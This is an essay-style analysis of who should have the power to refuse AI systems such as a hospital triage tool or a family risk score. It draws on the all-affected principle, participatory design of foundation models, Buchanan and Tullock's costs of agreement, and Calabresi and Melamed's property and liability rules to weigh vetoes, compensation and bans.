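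Goodin has since explained why places like Trenton seemed to be natural electorates. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that living nearby used to be a good proxy for how much people affected each other, because neighbours dealt with each other more often, more deeply and over more subjects than strangers did. It is now a poor proxy because people can do so much to each other from far away. Goodin would give distant people a vote too, though perhaps only on the laws that affect them. A town vote is a reasonable way to decide about a data centre's noise, which still bothers mainly the neighbours, but it would leave out many of the applicants whom a hiring tool turns down, since they may live in fifty countries.

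The main alternatives are narrower. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* defines the all-subjected principle as giving a say only to people who are subject to a decision, and the affinity principle as giving a say only to people with national, social or cultural ties.

### A triage tool in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that reads arriving patients' symptoms and medical records and suggests who should see a doctor first. Nurses do this sorting, known as triage, now. The hospital serves a town of 200,000 people and wants to let those affected refuse the tool, but every way of deciding who counts as affected has a problem.

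| Who may refuse | Reason for choosing them | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the waiting room | The tool will rank them | They are ill and will be gone tomorrow |
| Everyone who came last year | Many will come again, and the hospital has their addresses | It leaves out people who first fall ill next year |
| All residents | Any of them might need the hospital | Healthy people can outvote those who depend on it |
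| Nurses and doctors | They have to use the tool | Their interests may differ from patients' |

Defining "affected" more narrowly shrinks the group only a little. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Mark Warren counts only effects on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That would exclude the vendor's shareholders but still include everyone in town, since any of them might need a doctor urgently.

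Influence could also depend on how much the tool affects each person, which Fung and Gray consider a more natural reading of the principle than equal votes. Suppose 2,000 residents have chronic illnesses and visit the department five times a year on average, while the other 198,000 average one visit every four years. With one vote each, the chronically ill have 1% of the votes. If the hospital weights votes by expected visits, they have about 17%. That seems fairer, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the hospital might prefer a formula that favours people who like its plan.

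Future patients seem to pose a harder problem, since some of them haven't been born. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that nothing we do can affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. This hardly helps the hospital, because most of the people it will treat in the next ten years are already alive and don't know that they will be ill.

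An organisation might let only its own staff make decisions, since they share its work and have to follow its orders, and let outsiders comment. That makes sense for deciding who runs a research laboratory. But the patients want to be able to refuse one use of a tool on themselves, not to run the hospital or the software company, and in an emergency they can't easily go elsewhere.

Perhaps no rule will pick out exactly the right people. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a warning sign. If a decision seriously affects people who have no influence over it, something may be wrong, and others should investigate. The hospital could then let a panel of nurses and patients' organisations decide, publish its rule for choosing them, and allow anyone left out to challenge that rule before an independent body. Somebody still has to make the first decision about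 whom to include, but it needn't be the manager who wants to buy the tool. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) similarly concludes that the boundaries of participation should depend on the setting, the decision and the people involved.

### When one group's refusal binds another

The people on the panel may want opposite things. Suppose the triage tool is better than nurses at spotting heart attacks but often underrates the pain of people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. The sickle cell association wants to refuse the tool, and the heart patients' association wants it. If either group can refuse the tool, people with heart attacks will wait longer. If the majority decides, sickle cell patients will probably be outvoted, because there are fewer of them.

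The hospital might exempt sickle cell patients from the tool and have a nurse assess them. But everyone is in the same queue, so the nurse still has to place these patients ahead of or behind people the tool has ranked. Improving the tool's pain scores would be better, and the threat of a veto gives the vendor a reason to improve them.

Members of one association may disagree too. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power. They cite British administrators in tropical Africa in the 1920s, who used local chiefs' authority to enforce colonial rules and could then claim that local people took part in government. An agency that picks a community's spokespeople can similarly get the consent it wants. Whether spokespeople accept or refuse a system, they gain power over everyone else in the community, so members need to be able to elect and dismiss them by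 secret ballot.

### Models that have no particular community

A general-purpose model makes the boundary problem worse because its developer doesn't know what people will use it for. The same model might summarise medical notes, tutor schoolchildren and look for fraud. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, reviewed several ways of involving people in such models, including asking them to rate pairs of answers, help write rules, or try to get unwanted output from the model. In nearly all cases the developers still decided what to do with the results. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much affected people can shape a model meant for almost everyone.

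One cause is that companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share that control. But a university or an open-source project would face some of the same difficulties, because people know most about their own circumstances and a universal model isn't made for any particular circumstances. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a teacher asked whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. That teacher could say much more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in the classroom.

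Suresh and colleagues propose dividing participation between three layers, which they name after parts of a floor.

- The *foundation* is the general model.
- The *subfloor* is a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as medicine. Non-profits, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would run it.
- The *surface* is one use in one place, such as a chatbot at a particular clinic.

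In one of their hypothetical cases, clinics are considering software that listens to doctors and patients and writes medical notes. It may make mistakes with some dialects, but no single clinic has enough recordings to check. Patients' organisations from different communities could pool recordings, name the errors they fear most and test the software. Each clinic's patients and staff would then use the results to decide whether they wanted it. Suresh and colleagues put the power to refuse mainly at this surface layer, and stress that a clinic can use the shared tests and still reject the software.

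This makes the boundary problem much easier to handle, because a clinic can find its own patients and staff far more easily than a company can find everyone its model might affect. But if the clinic refuses the software, the general model still exists. Its developer has already trained it on people's writing, and it may still take work from translators who have no connection to the clinic. For such complaints, Suresh and colleagues suggest collective action by a whole field. Journalists and publishers could organise through a media union, demand that developers remove their work from training data, and charge for its future use. Like Te Hiku, they would have something developers want, and acting together would give them more leverage than separate lawsuits.

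Suresh and colleagues leave open where one subfloor should end and the next begin, and they admit that a body responsible for the whole English language might concentrate power again. They also don't settle who is responsible when a fault in the general model passes through a subfloor and harms someone at a clinic.

### What a private panel cannot authorise

Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private bodies can't stand in for democratic politics. A hospital or software company doesn't give a panel public authority by convening it. Citizens have a right to shape the practices that govern their lives and to hold decision-makers to account, while people invited by a company have only the rights the company gives them. Birhane and colleagues think that matters of great public concern, especially the use of force to carry out the law, need the stronger legitimacy of democratic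 institutions. They also note that invitations tend to miss the worst-off, such as people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people.

A vendor can't justify a police system by saying that its own panel of residents approved it. Likewise, if an elected council has voted to use a family risk score, twelve parents chosen by the vendor have no obvious right to stop it. They would have a stronger claim if a legislature had created the veto and set rules for choosing who holds it, as German law does for works councils.

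Even if elected institutions are trustworthy, a council vote is probably not enough by itself, because a council votes on only a few of the systems its departments use and people under investigation are a small share of its voters. Birhane and colleagues' argument therefore seems to support legally established powers to reject a system, with participation adding knowledge that councillors lack. Councillors would not have to make every decision themselves.

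### The cost of reaching agreement

Even the right group may need a lot of time and effort to agree. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which future votes they will win.

If any one resident could order street repairs at everyone's expense, the town would repair far too many streets, because each resident would get all the benefit of a smooth road but pay only a small part of the bill. Buchanan and Tullock call the harm that other people's decisions do to someone an *external cost*. This cost shrinks as more people have to agree to a decision, and it disappears when everyone must agree, because nobody will accept a decision that leaves them worse off.

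But persuading more people also takes more time and effort. When a project needs only a few supporters, its backers can replace anyone who asks for too much. When it needs everyone, each person controls something that nobody else can supply and can demand the whole benefit in return for agreeing, which gives people a reason to hold out. Buchanan and Tullock's cost of decision-making also includes the worthwhile agreements that people never reach. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

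Requiring every group's consent can make approval unlikely even when each group is very likely to accept. If a system needs the consent of ten groups, and each consents independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten consent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If nine out of ten are enough, the chance is 74%, and if eight are enough, it is 93%. Real groups influence each other and often agree for the same reasons, so the chance that all ten consent could be much higher than 35%, but it can't exceed 90%.

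In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that if reaching agreement took no effort, a rational person would always want unanimous consent, so that effort is the only good economic reason to accept less. They see nothing special about a simple majority and recommend near-unanimity when a decision could severely harm people. By this standard, patients should have much more power over a triage tool that could leave them to die in a queue than over the tone of a hospital's chatbot.

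The theory depends on people not knowing which side of a decision they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance to a society divided into lasting groups, one of which already has more power. Parents who receive benefits know that they will probably be given a risk score. Better-off voters know that they probably won't, so they have little reason to choose a rule that protects the people being scored.

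Changing the system may therefore be better than changing the voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to need less protection from laws that apply to everyone equally. If a score used rich families' records as well as poor families', the rest of the electorate would have a reason to ask whether it was any good.

### Consent or compensation

A veto is one of several ways the law can protect people from a harmful project. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes the three named in its title.

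- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants to take something from its owner has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. The owner has a veto.
- Under a *liability rule*, others can take or damage it without the owner's consent if they pay compensation that a court or other public body sets.
- Under a *rule of inalienability*, the owner isn't allowed to sell it in some or all circumstances.

One house can come under all three rules. A neighbour needs the owner's agreement to buy it, the government can take it for a road if it pays the owner, and a sale may be invalid if the owner was drunk.

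To compare these rules, suppose an AI system gives 1,000 people a benefit of 1 unit each and causes 50 others a loss of 5 units each. The total benefit is 1,000 and the total loss is 250, so the net gain is 750. Suppose also that people can pay each other in the same units.

| Rule and result | Each of the 1,000 | Each of the 50 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, and the system goes ahead | +1 | −5 | 750 |
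| Compensation of 5 units per person | +0.75 | 0 | 750 |
| Compensation of only 3 units per person | +0.85 | −2 | 750 |
| Veto, and the 50 agree for 10 units each | +0.5 | +5 | 750 |
| Veto, and no agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whenever the system goes ahead, the net gain is 750, and the rule affects only who gets it. Under consultation, the 50 can explain their losses but still bear them. Compensation protects them if the official who sets it gets the amount right. With a veto, they can set their own price and may end up better off than before, but there is also a risk that nobody gains anything.

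That risk arises even though a bargain would benefit everyone. If each of the 50 has a separate veto and holds out for 21 units, they want 1,050 in total, which is more than the system is worth. The people who benefit from the system may also prevent a bargain. If 800 of the 1,000 claim the system is worthless to them, hoping others will pay, the remaining 200 can't raise 250 units even by giving up their entire benefit.

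Calabresi and Melamed illustrate both problems with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres. It has 1,000 owners, who value their plots at $8,000 each, and a nearby town would pay $10 million to turn it into a park. The park is worth $2 million more than the land, yet it may never be built, because owners hold out for a share of the surplus and townspeople understate what they would pay. Governments use compulsory purchase to get round this, but an owner who loves the place may value their plot at $12,000 and receive only the market price.

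If the 50 people choose one body to hold their veto, no individual can hold out, but the body may accept a deal that leaves some of them worse off. Suppose 26 of them would lose 2 units each and the other 24 would lose 8.25 each, for the same total of 250. A majority could accept 5 units per person. The 26 would then each gain 3 units, while the other 24 would each lose 3.25, even though their representatives had consented. An official who paid everyone the average loss would undercompensate the same 24 people.

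### Harms that payment cannot settle

Some harms have no price that everyone could accept as objective. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of someone who wants to sell himself into slavery, which would cause other people distress that no court could price. In such cases, they say, the state must either ignore the harm or forbid the sale.

Money can largely make up for a month's delay in a benefit payment. It can't compensate a patient who died because a triage tool put her too far down the queue, though it may help her family. It also doesn't resolve the objection that a tool is wrong to treat poverty as a sign of danger.

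If people can sell their consent, it also protects the poor less than the rich. Calabresi and Melamed point out that what people will pay for silence or noise depends partly on their wealth. A family behind on rent might accept $500 for access to its medical records, while a richer family would refuse $50,000. The first family's low price would reflect its need for money much more than how much it cared about privacy.

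A ban prevents such bargains. Oakland's prohibition of predictive policing works somewhat like a rule of inalienability, because the residents of one street can't sell the police permission to use the technology there, even if they want to. One system may need different rules for different harms. A hospital could compensate patients for a scheduling error, ask for consent before recording their conversations, and be forbidden to pass the recordings to the immigration authorities, however much it offered to pay the patients.

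### Existing practices and absent beneficiaries

A veto over new systems favours the existing system, good or bad. Nurses also make mistakes in triage, and patients did not get to vote on the present arrangements. If nurses leave 40 patients a year waiting dangerously long, and an AI triage tool would reduce this to 25, refusing the tool means 15 more patients a year wait dangerously long.

This is a strong objection to treating "no system" as the safe choice. The hospital should have to publish the failures of its present method beside the tool's expected errors, so that the panel compares two imperfect ways of sorting patients. Once the tool is in use, however, the same bias towards the existing arrangement favours the tool. If removing it requires everyone's agreement, the vendor's supporters can block its removal, so the hospital should have to renew the panel's consent from time to time.

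People may also accept more new projects if they know they can stop the bad ones. Buchanan and Tullock cite the economist Knut Wicksell, who thought that some public spending programmes that lack majority support under the usual methods of finance could pass quickly if they needed nearly everyone's approval. The proposers would then presumably have to spread the costs so that almost everyone gained.

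People who would have benefited from a rejected system may never learn that they lost anything. Next year's heart attack patients have no association to represent them yet, and children whom a risk score might protect can't vote on it. They are just as absent when a hospital or agency decides alone, so their absence is no reason to leave the decision to officials. Somebody should have the job of speaking for them. Officials often say they already do this, but someone who gains nothing from the purchase should estimate the benefits.

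### Knowledge and the work of refusing

Patients know less about machine learning than a vendor does, but an engineer who has never worked in an emergency department also has a lot to learn. Birhane and colleagues use the term "epistemic burden" for the work of learning enough to question a proposal or decide about it, and they place that burden on everyone in the process. Patients can refuse a tool without knowing how it works, but they need to know how often it goes wrong for people like them. If the vendor can't tell them, they have reasonable grounds to refuse.

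The work itself may be a more serious difficulty. If a hospital panel has 15 members who each spend 20 hours on every proposal, and the hospital makes 12 proposals a year, the members work 3,600 hours in total, about as much as two full-time employees. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that even good opportunities to participate take time and energy that people may not want to give, and Himmelreich argues that the burden of participation leads to injustice.

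The burden grows if an agency can keep asking, because it needs approval only once. Suppose the agency proposes a risk score every year, and a parents' council rejects it with probability 0.9 each time. If the votes are independent, the council has a 35% chance of rejecting the score ten times in a row, the same as the chance that ten groups all consent. The members may also tire over the ten years.

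Pay and a small staff would make the work fairer, but reducing the number of decisions would help even more. A rule could bar the agency from proposing a rejected system again for three years unless the system had changed substantially, and the council could refuse a whole category of systems at once. Suresh and colleagues' shared tests would also spare fifty clinics from each investigating the same software.

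### Vetoes with limits

These costs are good reasons to limit a veto, but each limit creates a way round it.

| Limit | What it prevents | How somebody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The veto expires after two years | A refusal that outlasts its reasons | The agency waits and asks again |
| The holders must give reasons | Blocking a system on a whim | A hostile reviewer dismisses every reason |
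| A minimum number must object | A single person holding out | The agency relies on people being too scattered to organise |
| A supermajority can override it | A small group blocking a large benefit | The people who gain outvote the people who lose |

In the worked case above, the 1,000 people who gain are 95% of everyone involved. If all 1,050 can vote on overriding the veto, the 50 will lose even under a nine-tenths majority rule. A safer rule would give the decision to a body that doesn't share in the benefit, or allow an override only if the 50 receive full compensation. The second option replaces the veto with a liability rule, so it shouldn't apply to harms that money can't settle.

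American zoning law has a limited veto of this kind, which Buchanan and Tullock mention as the "20 per cent protest rule". Typically, if the owners of a fifth of the nearby land object to a change in how someone may use a plot, the city council can approve the change only by a larger majority than usual. This lets a substantial group of neighbours make approval harder without letting one neighbour block it. The rule works because the council can identify the neighbours from a map. A child welfare agency could find the families in its records, but those families can't easily find each other, so the agency or an independent body would have to contact them without revealing their names.

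The right limit on a veto also depends on why people refuse. If patients reject a triage tool because nobody has tested it on people with sickle cell disease, their veto could reasonably expire when good test results arrive. Expiry makes much less sense when parents reject a neglect risk score because they say being poor isn't neglect, since a more accurate score wouldn't address their objection.
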